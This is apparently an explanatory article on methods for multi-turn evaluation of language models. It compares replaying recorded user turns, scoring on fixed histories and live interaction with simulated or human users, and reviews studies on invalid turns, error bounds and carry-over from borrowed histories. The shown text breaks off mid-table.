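# Replaying fixed user turns versus live interaction in multi-turn evaluation of language models

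## What is held fixed in a multi-turn test

Multi-turn evaluation tests language models on conversations of several messages rather than on single questions. The model being tested, the *target model*, writes the assistant's side. Evaluators can supply the user's side in two broad ways. They can reuse messages written earlier, which costs little and gives every model the same user messages. Or they can have a user read each answer and reply to it, where the user is either a person or a second language model playing one (a *simulated user*).

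A user's next message usually depends on the assistant's last answer, so recorded user messages can stop making sense when a different model gives different answers. In live interaction, human users are slow and expensive to recruit, and simulated users may not behave like people. Methods differ in which parts of the conversation the evaluator holds fixed, and the same model can pass under one method and fail under another.

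### How an answer becomes input

Each time a chat model has to answer, it receives the whole conversation so far, with labels that mark which turns came from the user and which from the assistant. It then generates the next assistant turn. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, a study that compares simulated users with real ones, write this down as sampling from a distribution that depends on all the earlier turns. In slightly simpler notation, let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the answer to it. The *history* $h_t$ is everything the model receives before it writes $a_t$:

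$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the target model, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning this notation comes from. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer in each situation. The tilde means "drawn at random from", since a model can give different answers to the same history.

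The target model's answer at turn one, including any mistakes, therefore becomes part of its input at turn two. But the formula also allows an evaluator to fill the earlier assistant turns with answers from another source, and the target model will continue from those. A history is *on-policy* if it contains the target model's own answers and *off-policy* if it contains answers from another source.

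### Four methods

Suppose an evaluator has a recorded conversation with user turns $u_t^{\text{data}}$ and answers $a_t^{\text{data}}$. The answers came from a *source model* (or a person), written $\pi_{\text{data}}$. For live conversations, let $T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h, a)$ be the distribution of what a real user writes next after history $h$ and answer $a$, and let $T_{\text{sim}}$ be the corresponding distribution for a simulated user.

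| Method | User turn $u_t$ | Earlier answers in $h_t$ | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history scoring | $u_t^{\text{data}}$ | $a_1^{\text{data}}, \ldots, a_{t-1}^{\text{data}}$ | The entire history |
| User-turn replay | $u_t^{\text{data}}$ | The target model's own | The user's words |
| Live interaction, simulated user | Drawn from $T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | The target model's own | The simulated user's model and instructions |
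| Live interaction, person | Drawn from $T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | The target model's own | At most the task |

In an invented example, a person asks an assistant to find a hotel in Lisbon for Friday night. The assistant offers the Aurora, the Belmar and the Castelo, in that order. The person writes "book the second one" and the assistant books the Belmar. An evaluator later wants to test a new model, which tends to respond to the opening request by asking about the budget.

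Under fixed-history scoring, the new model has no chance to answer the opening request with a question. It receives that request, a list of three hotels labelled as its own earlier answer, and then "book the second one". It books the Belmar and passes. The test measures whether the model can work out what "the second one" refers to, which is a reasonable thing to measure, but it doesn't measure how the model opens a conversation.

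Under user-turn replay, the new model receives the opening request and replies with a question about the budget. The next message it receives is "book the second one", but there is no second one. The model's answer has departed from the recorded one in a way that matters later (*divergence*), which makes the recorded message an *invalid user turn*. A careful model replies that it has not suggested any hotels yet, and a grader that checks for a booking at the Belmar fails it. This is a *verdict flip*, because the model and the recording are the same as before and only the method has changed.

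A second kind of invalid turn is easier to miss. Suppose the new model does offer the three hotels, but lists the Castelo second. "Book the second one" still makes sense, but it now has a different correct answer.

A simulated user would work from an instruction, for example to book a hotel in Lisbon on Friday for no more than 120 euros. When the target model asks about the budget, the simulated user gives the figure, the model offers two hotels under it, and the user picks one. The conversation now differs from the recorded one but may still end in a good booking, so the grader has to judge the outcome instead of matching the recorded answer. However, the simulated user's replies may not be realistic. Dou and colleagues found that when simulated users' instructions lacked a detailed user profile, they often wrote longer, more polite messages than people did. A person might type "not too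 pricey", ask what hotels in Lisbon normally cost, or close the window. In a live test with people, the target model has to handle this kind of behavior, which varies from person to person.

### The two errors

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put the weaknesses of recorded and simulated conversations into one set of symbols. Their subject is training: a model that practises only on recorded histories, or only with a simulated user, may do badly with real people. The quantities carry over to testing with little change. (In their algorithm the user turn numbered $t$ comes after the answer numbered $t$. Here $u_t$ is the message that $a_t$ answers, and turns count from one.)

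The first error concerns histories. Let $d_t^{\pi}$ be the distribution of histories at turn $t$ when the target model itself has held the conversation, and $d_t^{\text{data}}$ the distribution in the recordings. The mismatch is

$$\Delta_t = \lVert d_t^{\pi} - d_t^{\text{data}} \rVert_1$$

To compute it, take every possible history, find the difference between its two probabilities, ignore the sign, and add up. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no history in common. At the first turn $\Delta_1 = 0$, provided the opening messages are the same. After that it can grow at each turn by at most $\varepsilon_t$, which measures how differently the two models answer the same recorded histories:

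$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_t^{\text{data}}} \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid h) - \pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid h) \rVert_1$$

In fixed-history scoring, the same target model writes the graded answer whether the history is recorded or its own, so only the histories differ. Its average score at turn $t$ can therefore differ between the two cases by at most $R_{\max}\Delta_t$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest score for one answer.

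In an invented version of the hotel case, the source model lists hotels straight away in 90% of conversations and asks about the budget in the rest, while the target model lists hotels in only 30%. Counting just those two kinds of answer, $\Delta_2$ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the target model handles the next message correctly 95% of the time after a list and 60% of the time after a budget question, it would score 91.5% on the recorded histories and 70.5% in its own conversations. The gap of 21 points is well inside the bound, and its direction depends entirely on the invented success rates. If the target model did better after budget questions than after lists, it would score lower on the recorded histories than in its own conversations.

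The second error concerns users. Wang and colleagues define it as the average distance between what real and simulated users would write next, taken over the histories and answers that occur in real conversations:

$$\delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)} \lVert T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h, a) - T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h, a) \rVert_1$$

If $J$ is the target model's expected total score over a conversation of $H$ turns, they prove that

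$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=1}^{H} (H - i + 1)\,\delta_i$$

An unrealistic reply at the start counts again at every later turn, because those turns belong to a conversation that a real user would not have produced. If $\delta$ is the same at each turn, the sum over $H$ turns is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $3\delta$ for two turns and $28\delta$ for seven, the longest conversation in the paper's experiments. The paper also proves a bound of the same form for the gap in total score between two policies, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$.

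These bounds describe the worst case and are loose. Over seven turns, two total scores can never differ by more than 14$R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative when $\delta$ is constant and above 0.5. $\delta$ also compares whole messages word for word. Two writers almost never produce the same sentence, so nearly any simulated user would have a $\delta$ close to the maximum of 2, even if its replies were sensible. The formulas show where error enters and why early turns matter more, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular simulated user is good enough.

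In the same notation, user-turn replay is a simulated user that ignores the model's answer and always sends $u_t^{\text{data}}$. If a real user would have sent exactly that message with probability $p$, the error at that turn is $2(1-p)$. A real user who has just been asked about their budget would almost never reply "book the second one", so $p$ is about zero and the error is close to its maximum of 2. An on-policy history under replay therefore contains the target model's own answers, but the user's messages do not respond to them. In fixed-history scoring, every recorded message follows the answer that prompted it, but the target model might never have produced that history.

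Wang and colleagues' training results suggest that neither error is always larger. They trained a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, on recorded histories and, separately, in live conversations with a simulated user guided only by a prompt. In mathematics tutoring, accuracy was 89.3% after live training and 85.0% after training on recorded histories. In document editing, live training scored 26.1 on BLEU (a measure of word overlap with a reference text), below both the 33.8 from recorded histories and the untrained model's 32.2. After the researchers fine-tuned the simulated user on example user turns, live training reached 91.5% in tutoring and 34.6 in editing, though the lead in editing was smaller than the spread between runs. The example turns came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the final evaluation. Because no real users took part, the experiment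 shows the effect of a mismatch between two simulated users, and applying the result to people remains an assumption.

### Where the well-known benchmarks fall

Published classifications divide multi-turn tests differently. Dou and colleagues ask only whether a benchmark has "dynamic interaction", which groups fixed-history scoring with user-turn replay even though the two fail in opposite ways. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, distinguish recorded logs, preset user queries and simulated users, which roughly match the first three rows of the table above. They say recorded logs allow controlled and consistent comparison, and they criticize simulated users because the conversations diverge in uncontrolled ways.

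MT-Bench, an early and widely adopted test, used user-turn replay. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions for it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and each model's own first answer stayed in the conversation when the second question arrived. Some second questions could follow almost anything, such as an instruction to rewrite the previous response with every sentence starting with the letter A. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used the same method over longer conversations, about seven turns on average. It kept each model's own answers in the history for its main results and substituted reference answers only in a side experiment. One of its four task types consists of questions about the assistant's previous response, which makes that type especially prone to divergence.

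In *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) graded each model's answer at every turn, using a fixed history of reference answers as the preceding dialogue. GPT-4 generated the 1,388 dialogues, and human annotators selected them. They left out the model's own earlier answers because each scripted turn depends on the exchange before it, and different answers would break the dialogue. They added that an identical history makes the comparison fairer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used live interaction instead, to test how agents gather information from a user over several exchanges. In this customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer from a hidden instruction and writes each message after receiving the agent's last one. The customer's goal and the starting database stay fixed, while the wording varies from run to run. By October 2026, τ-bench also had a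 telecom domain in which the simulated customer has its own tools, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark.

Later benchmarks still used fixed histories. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model's task is to answer the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) likewise grades only the answer to the final message, after a history of up to ten turns. Its histories began as live conversations between one language model, playing a user who tried to provoke mistakes, and another drawn at random from a pool of six. Human annotators then edited them. The researchers tested the same six models on the finished set, so for each model, some histories began as on-policy and the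 rest came from its competitors.

Live interaction with people is rarer. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine models. The participants chose which mathematics problem to work on or which document to write. Chatbot Arena, the other half of Zheng and colleagues' paper, fixes even less about the conversation, only that both models receive the same question. Visitors bring their own questions, talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the one they prefer.

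## How recorded user messages stop fitting the conversation

Some recorded user messages, such as "make it shorter", make sense after almost any answer. Others depend on a detail of the recorded answer and become invalid under user-turn replay when the target model's answer lacks that detail. Some kinds of invalid message mainly disadvantage models that ask questions, while others disadvantage models that make fewer mistakes than the source model.

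### Kinds of invalid user turn

A recorded message can refer to something that was said in the original conversation but not in the replay. In one recorded conversation, a person asked for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb, received the answer "Punch in the Face" and then asked "How did it fare?" Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, replayed these questions to a question-answering model. The model failed to answer the first question, so "it" in the second had nothing to refer to.

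A recorded message can also answer a question that the target model never asked. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a restaurant search in which the recorded system asks about price and the user replies "Expensive would be great." A different system asks which part of town the user prefers and gets the same reply, which leaves its question unanswered.

Each of these failures can occur alone. If the new system names a restaurant without asking about price, "Expensive would be great" answers a question the system never asked, but no question goes unanswered. If a model asks about allergies before it gives a recipe, and the recorded user's next message is "now suggest a dessert", the message is easy to understand but leaves the question about allergies unanswered. A model that checks what the user needs will run into this second failure more often than a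 model that guesses.

Some recorded messages correct an error that the target model has not made. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a developer who objects when a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) commits a change to the project's history too early. A target agent that waits to commit would get the same objection. Recorded complaints concern the source model's mistakes, so the more of those mistakes a target model avoids, the more undeserved complaints it receives. The recorded user never saw the target model's new mistakes, so no message corrects them. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed messages can also come at the wrong time when an agent takes a different path. A request for tests might arrive before there is anything to test.

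The correct answer to a recorded message can also change, as it did with the reordered hotel list. Li and colleagues found a case in a conversation about the band Testament. Asked for other interesting aspects of the article, the recorded answerer mentioned that Steve Di Giorgio had returned to the band, while the model mentioned that the bassist Greg Christian had left. The next recorded question was "What happened following this change in crew?" It reads naturally after either answer, so nothing in the transcript looks odd, but after the model's answer it refers to Christian's departure instead of Di Giorgio's return. A grader that compares the model's reply with the recorded one may therefore mark a correct reply as wrong.

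In real conversations, users often react to the assistant's previous answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Excluding opening messages, about 45% either asked the assistant to try again or gave positive feedback. The other 55% were new requests, which are more likely to still fit when replayed, though some continued the earlier theme. *PersonaForge* (2026) used a list of correction words to detect explicit error signals from users, and found them in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents. A request such as "shorter, please" can fit many different answers, so neither figure measures how often replayed turns are invalid.

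### How one failure leads to others

Suppose the new model in the hotel example responds to "book the second one" by saying it hasn't suggested any hotels yet and asking about the budget again. A live user would now give a figure, but the next recorded message is "great, is breakfast included?" The model can ask about the budget a third time, or it can make up a hotel and answer the question. If it does the latter, the invented hotel becomes part of the history for every later answer.

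Cheng and colleagues show the start of such a chain in a taxi booking. The system asks where the user will be departing from, and the recorded user replies "I want to arrive by 12:45." The system then asks for the destination, still without the departure point. Unless a later message happens to contain it, the booking can't succeed, and the final grade would record a failure even though the system had asked for the right information.

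A chain of mismatches can also end when the recorded user moves on to an unrelated request. If the user stops asking about the hotel and asks for a train to Porto, the model can handle that request regardless of what happened earlier. Mismatches therefore spread furthest when each step needs the result of the previous one, and least when the user makes a series of separate requests.

The same problem limits experiments that change the assistant's earlier answers in a recorded conversation to measure their effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses this method and notes that a real user might also have changed their later messages. The measured effects hold only for the user messages in the recording.

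### The Princeton study

Li and colleagues at Princeton University published the most detailed count of invalid turns in December 2021, before the current generation of chat assistants. They used QuAC, a set of conversations in which one crowd worker asked questions about a topic without seeing the source text, and another answered by copying part of it or marked the question as unanswerable. Researchers normally tested models on QuAC by fixed-history scoring, with the human answers in the history, and used F1 to measure word overlap with the recorded answer.

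The study compared four models: BERT (a simple baseline), GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD. All four could only copy a stretch of text or return "cannot answer". For each model and each of 100 passages, the researchers aimed to collect three conversations with three different people. Each person saw the topic, some background and the first QuAC question, then asked the model 8 to 12 questions. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

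Judging the answers was also difficult. After the conversation, each questioner read the passage and marked the model's answers as right or wrong. They tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking whether the passage held an answer, and to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. The researchers therefore had two more people judge every answer and took the majority of the three verdicts. Agreement in this second round was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.598 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

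To count invalid questions, Li and colleagues examined 100 QuAC conversations replayed to ExCorD, the model with the best published score. With ExCorD's own answers in the history, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid. They sorted these into three groups:

- **Unresolved reference (44.0%).** The question contains a word such as "it" or "she", or a phrase such as "the festival", that the new history doesn't explain.
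- **Incoherence (39.1%).** The question doesn't fit the flow of the conversation. In one case it asked whether Billy Graham retired "after his mumps diagnosis", when the conversation had not mentioned mumps. A model could still find the answer in the passage.
- **Changed answer (16.9%).** The question still makes sense but now has a different correct answer, as in the Testament example.

The unresolved references stemmed from the model's answer to the previous question. In 39.8% of cases, the model had answered that question incorrectly, and in 9.5% it had wrongly returned "cannot answer". In 13.6%, the recorded answer was longer than the model's, and the next question depended on the extra part. In the remaining 37.0%, the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question such as "Are there any other interesting aspects?"

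Replay can therefore penalize good answers. The 37.0% is about 16% of all invalid questions, or roughly one in 27 questions in the recordings. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not trace the causes of the other two groups, and some of the answers that were only shorter may also have been correct.

The 23% figure is specific to this setting. ExCorD made more mistakes than a current model would on such passages, which probably raised the figure. But QuAC models never ask questions, so the figure doesn't cover cases where a chat assistant asks for clarification and the next recorded message doesn't answer it.

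### How failures add up

A modest failure rate per message can affect most conversations. If each of seven later turns had an independent 23% chance of being invalid, all seven would be valid in only about 16% of conversations:

$$(1 - 0.23)^7 \approx 0.16$$

Real failures are correlated. One divergence can spoil several later messages, and some recorded conversations consist of self-contained questions while others build on every answer. Suppose half the conversations had a failure rate of 5% per turn and the other half 41%. The average would still be 23%, but about 36% of conversations would contain no invalid turn. If all seven turns failed together or not at all, that share would rise to 77%. Clustering thus leaves fewer conversations with invalid turns, but those conversations contain more of them. An evaluator who knows only the average rate can't tell how many conversations are affected.

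### Which method ranked the models correctly

In the Princeton study, replay ranked the models in the same order as people did, despite its invalid questions. Fixed-history scoring, the other automatic method, did not. The table gives the results in percent. Live scores are the share of answers that people judged correct, while the automatic scores are F1, so the rows can be compared only by how they rank the models.

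| Questions and method | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: live, human judges | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| All: fixed-history scoring | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| All: user-turn replay | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Answerable only: live, human judges | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| Answerable only: fixed-history scoring | 61.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| Answerable only: user-turn replay | 52.7 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 59.2 |

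On all questions, fixed-history scoring ranked GraphFlow above BERT, but people ranked it below. On answerable questions alone, fixed-history scoring ranked GraphFlow first, but people ranked it third. Replay matched the human ranking in both cases. A likely reason is that replay makes each model continue from its own mistakes, as in a live conversation. The invalid questions probably lowered every model's score without changing the ranking.

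This evidence in favor of replay is limited, because it covers only four models and people rated two of them, HAM and ExCorD, almost equally. The human scores of BERT and GraphFlow differ by 1.6 points. With about 3,700 questions per model, the standard error of that difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 0.9 points, or more if answers within a conversation are related. The reversal could therefore be partly noise.

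For each pair of models, Li and colleagues also checked whether each automatic method gave the same winner as the human evaluation on individual passages. Every automatic method, including two variants that repaired invalid questions, matched the human result on fewer than 70% of passages, and fixed-history scoring matched least often. Guessing would match about 50%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human results, since each passage had only about 37 to 40 live questions per model.

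Live questioners also adapted their questions to the model's answers. In conversations with BERT, HAM and ExCorD, 33% to 35% of the questions had no answer in the passage, compared with 20.2% in the QuAC recordings. When a model returned "cannot answer", people had less to follow up on, so they asked more questions that were open-ended or unanswerable. GraphFlow returned "cannot answer" much less often, and only 20.6% of the questions it received were unanswerable. Replay can't reproduce this effect, even when every recorded message is valid, because it gives every model the same questions.

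Cheng and colleagues found a similar change of ranking in task-oriented dialogue, where a system books hotels, restaurants or taxis. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 such dialogues. Under replay, a system called MTTOD had the highest success rate, at 85.4%, and UBAR had 82.8%. With a simulated user that responded to each system, UBAR led with 92.0% to MTTOD's 91.0%. The researchers also trained a classifier to judge whether neighboring messages belonged together. Replayed dialogues scored about 83 out of 100, the original human dialogues 93.1 and the simulated ones 96 to 97. The low score under replay is consistent with the examples of mismatched replies. But the classifier seems to give higher scores to predictable exchanges, since it rated simulated dialogues above human ones, so the gap doesn't measure invalid turns alone. The higher success rates with the simulated user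 could also mean that it was easier to serve.

### A parallel problem in recommender tests

Conversational recommenders suggest items, such as films, in a dialogue. Researchers usually test them by fixed-history scoring, which counts the system's next suggestion as correct if it matches the recorded one. The user's messages still fit the conversation, but a good suggestion that differs from the recording counts as an error. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, note that in ReDial, a widely used set of film conversations, more than 80% of cases have only one correct item. People seeking a recommendation rarely have one particular film in mind, so scoring against a single item can understate a system's quality. In other cases, the score overstates quality because the "correct" item had already come up in the conversation.

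Bernard and Balog compared published test scores with 467 live dialogues in which real users reported whether they were satisfied. The dialogues covered nine systems, eight of which had a published score for Recall@1, a measure of how often the top suggestion matches the recorded item. The rankings by Recall@1 and by satisfaction were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). The live results also reversed some earlier conclusions. Systems trained on the OpenDialKG dataset had higher Recall@1 than those trained on the ReDial dataset, but users preferred the ReDial version for three of the four designs that had both.

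The recordings may be only part of the cause, because the comparison changed both the metric and the conversations. Counting how often users accepted a suggestion in the live dialogues gave a τ of 0.67. Simulated users did not solve the problem either, since the better of two simulators produced a ranking with a τ of only 0.366 against real users' satisfaction.

### Evidence from current models

No published study appears to have repeated the Princeton count with current chat models on ordinary recorded conversations. The closest is a check in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which tested how six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, respond to signs of distress. Every model received the same 25 everyday requests in the same order. To see whether these messages still made sense, the researchers examined 30 conversations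 with 750 user turns. A language model flagged turns that ignored a direct question, contradicted the conversation or assumed something the tested model had never said, and one of the researchers then reviewed the flags.

After the review, 55 of the 750 turns (7.3%) remained flagged, and the reviewer judged none jarring enough to affect the conversation. In one case, a model had declined to help plan a trip because of worrying remarks in the first message, and the scripted user later repeated the request. The model still gave a coherent reply.

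Peart and colleagues wrote their messages to produce predictable answers, and many, such as "make it less cheesy", would fit almost any reply, so the low number doesn't show that current models have made replay safe. The screening rules also didn't cover messages that still read naturally but whose correct answer had changed. That gap matters little in this test, because the grader assesses only how the model responds to distress, but it would matter in a test that compares answers with a recorded solution. The check does show that careful writing can keep a long script usable across several models.

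In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) measured how often models diverge from a recorded conversation, but did not count the user messages that become invalid. They kept the user messages from recorded customer-service and task dialogues and had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite the assistant's turns. In 16.4% to 20.2% of those turns, every attempt was the wrong type of response, typically a call to a tool (a piece of outside software, such as a booking system) where the recorded assistant had asked the user for missing information. In ordinary replay, the user's next message would then answer a question the model had not asked. Even with up to eight attempts at each, the models reproduced only 44.1% to 50.8% of the recorded tool calls. The researchers steered each conversation back toward the recording after a mismatch, so replay without this correction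 would probably diverge further. Larger models might do better.

Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence from coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of the replay methods they tested holds each recorded message back until its conditions are met. When the agent diverged from the recording, this method usually had no suitable message. In 96.1% of 178 replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. The setting was demanding, since half of the replays used an agent instructed to avoid the actions the user had objected to.

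Replay could change scores even if few of the recorded messages are odd. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying user turns recorded with one current model to another often moved the verdict toward the first model's result, though the paper did not count invalid turns.

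## Grading a model on another model's conversation

Fixed-history scoring largely avoids invalid user turns, but the recorded answers affect what the target model writes next. Well-written answers can raise the target model's score above what it would earn in its own conversation, and badly written ones can lower it. The effect varies in size between models and may not show in an average score.

### What carries over from earlier answers

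Suppose the recorded assistant in the hotel example described each of the three hotels in a cheerful paragraph, promised a sea view at the Belmar without checking, and searched for rooms with the date written as 2026-12-11. A target model that continues this conversation may keep the cheerful tone, repeat the promise about the view, and use the same date format when it makes the booking. The copied date format could help it pass, but the promise about the view counts against it even though the source model made that mistake.

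The target model has little way to tell from the history that another system wrote the earlier answers, since the labels are the same either way. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier assistant turns in some conversations with unrelated filler text. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

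Huang and colleagues also counted how often material from earlier answers carries over when it shouldn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 responses that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations and flagged 104 of them (14.3%), in 59 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or structure of an earlier answer although the user had asked for something else. It also reused faulty code and repeated false statements. In another example, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. The new code kept a setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug. In the paper's standard set-up, the conversation history contains the answers recorded in the dataset, so much of the carried-over material probably came from older ChatGPT models.

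To test whether the length of the history caused the carry-over, the researchers took the 96 flagged responses in the three most common categories and replaced all earlier assistant turns with filler of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the checker found no carry-over in any of the new responses. That makes length an unlikely cause, but a result close to zero was to be expected, because a false statement can hardly carry over once it is gone from the history. Some flags would probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

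### Wrong answers in the history

Mistakes in the history can lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history and measured its accuracy on later turns. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, including in large models. The paper calls this self-conditioning and distinguishes it from the general decline that comes with long inputs. But when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong.

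Reasoning doesn't prevent every kind of carry-over, though. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B as a reasoning model. In one of their examples, a user asked it to reflect on a piece of code, and it wrote another version instead.

Earlier errors can also change which problems a model solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on each problem 50 times with a clean history and 50 times after earlier mistakes. The rank correlation between the two sets of results would be close to 1 if the mistakes made every problem a little harder but kept the problems in the same order of difficulty. After two earlier assistant errors, it was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model tested on different problems, the correlation fell from 0.30 after two errors to about zero after ten.

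These correlations suggest that, for at least some models, success on a problem in isolation is a poor guide to success on the same problem after errors the model didn't make. A benchmark whose histories contain the source model's errors therefore partly tests resistance to those errors. That may be worth testing, but it is a different ability from avoiding such errors. The correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell, since a model that failed nearly every problem after the errors would also show a low correlation because its results would hardly vary.

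### Correct answers in the history

Many benchmarks instead use histories in which every earlier answer is correct. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONFETTI* why this can make scores too high. Their benchmark tests whether models call the right tools during a conversation. Human annotators wrote 109 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Wherever the recorded assistant called a tool, the target model receives the correct conversation up to that point, including all earlier calls and their results, and must produce the next call.

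Alkhouli and colleagues chose this method because it isolates the model's behavior at each turn and avoids errors by a simulated user. But they warn that correct histories can artificially inflate scores on later turns. The earlier answers serve as examples of the expected style, which a model can adapt to without further training. They can also show which calls depend on others. For instance, an assistant has to look up an employee's ID before it can find out how many days of holiday the employee has left. If the history already contains such a pair of calls, the target model can copy the pattern.

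CONFETTI's grading may add to the first problem because it scores text values in a tool call by their similarity to the annotators' wording. A model that picks up the annotators' habits from the conversation history could gain points for imitating them.

The paper's evidence that correct histories inflate scores is suggestive at most. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, and Alkhouli and colleagues say this could be an artifact of those histories. But only 25 of the 313 examples in that comparison came from the longest group, with 11 or more user turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large did worse there. The researchers didn't test the explanation by running the models on their own histories. Models could also score poorly even with a correct history. On requests that needed two calls in a row, the best model scored 21.5%, even though it received the correct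 first call and its result before making the second.

Scores can become inflated even if the model copies nothing. All it takes is that the model's own errors would have made later errors more likely. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $q$ while its history is free of errors, and with a lower probability $r$ once the history contains at least one. With a correct recorded history, it scores $q$ at every turn. In its own conversation, the history at turn $t$ is still free of errors with probability $q^{t-1}$, so the recorded history inflates its score by

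$$I_t = (q - r)(1 - q^{t-1})$$

With invented values of 95% for $q$ and 80% for $r$, the inflation is zero at the first turn, 5.5 points at the tenth and 9.3 at the twentieth. For a weaker model with values of 85% and 70%, it is 11.5 points at the tenth turn. At that turn, the two models would be 16 points apart in their own conversations but only 10 points apart on correct histories. For a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on earlier errors, like the Qwen3 reasoning models, $r$ equals $q$ and there is no inflation. Under these assumptions, correct histories raise scores most for the models whose accuracy would have fallen furthest in their own conversations.

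### Leaving the earlier answers out

An evaluator who doesn't want another model's answers in the history could keep the user's messages and delete the assistant's. Huang and colleagues tried this by replacing each earlier answer with a short placeholder. A language-model judge then compared the target model's responses with and without the full history. Deleting the answers lowered response quality modestly when they came from the recorded conversation, but often made little difference when the target model had written them itself.

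One possible explanation is that the recorded answers were better than those of the tested models, three of which were small or medium-sized open models. Another is that the target model's own answers were less useful because the user wasn't talking about them. The user's messages came from the recording in both cases, so some probably didn't fit a history that contained the target model's answers. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of user turns as largely self-contained. The other turns depend on something earlier, though often only on the user's own previous messages.

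*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* studied conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. The researchers replaced every earlier assistant answer with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the same model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller comparison, filler of the same length as the original answers had nearly the same effect, so the gain didn't come from a shorter history.

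The average change was small, but scores on tool-calling tasks rose by 0.223 and scores on coding tasks fell by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose. Among the 1,924 conversations with a pass or fail verdict, 26% of the verdicts changed, with 303 of 595 failures becoming passes and 195 of 1,329 passes becoming failures. Because these changes partly offset each other, the pass rate rose by only 5.6 points.

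Deleting the assistant's answers to remove the source model's influence therefore takes away misleading material in some conversations and necessary material in others, so it is not a neutral method. How much of each it removes depends on the task and the model.

### Better and worse versions of the same history

The most direct test of borrowed histories comes from role-play, where a user chats with a model that plays a fictional character. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote two new versions of the character's side of five real conversations, each more than 20 rounds long. One version was specific, natural and responsive to the user, while the other was generic and repetitive. Both kept the user's messages, the plot and all established facts, and neither could contain contradictions or refusals.

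Four models then continued both versions from 20 points in each conversation, which gave 100 replies per model and version. No reply became part of the history, so each one followed only the rewritten character's text. A language-model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for general role-play quality, without considering any particular user's taste.

| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
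|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
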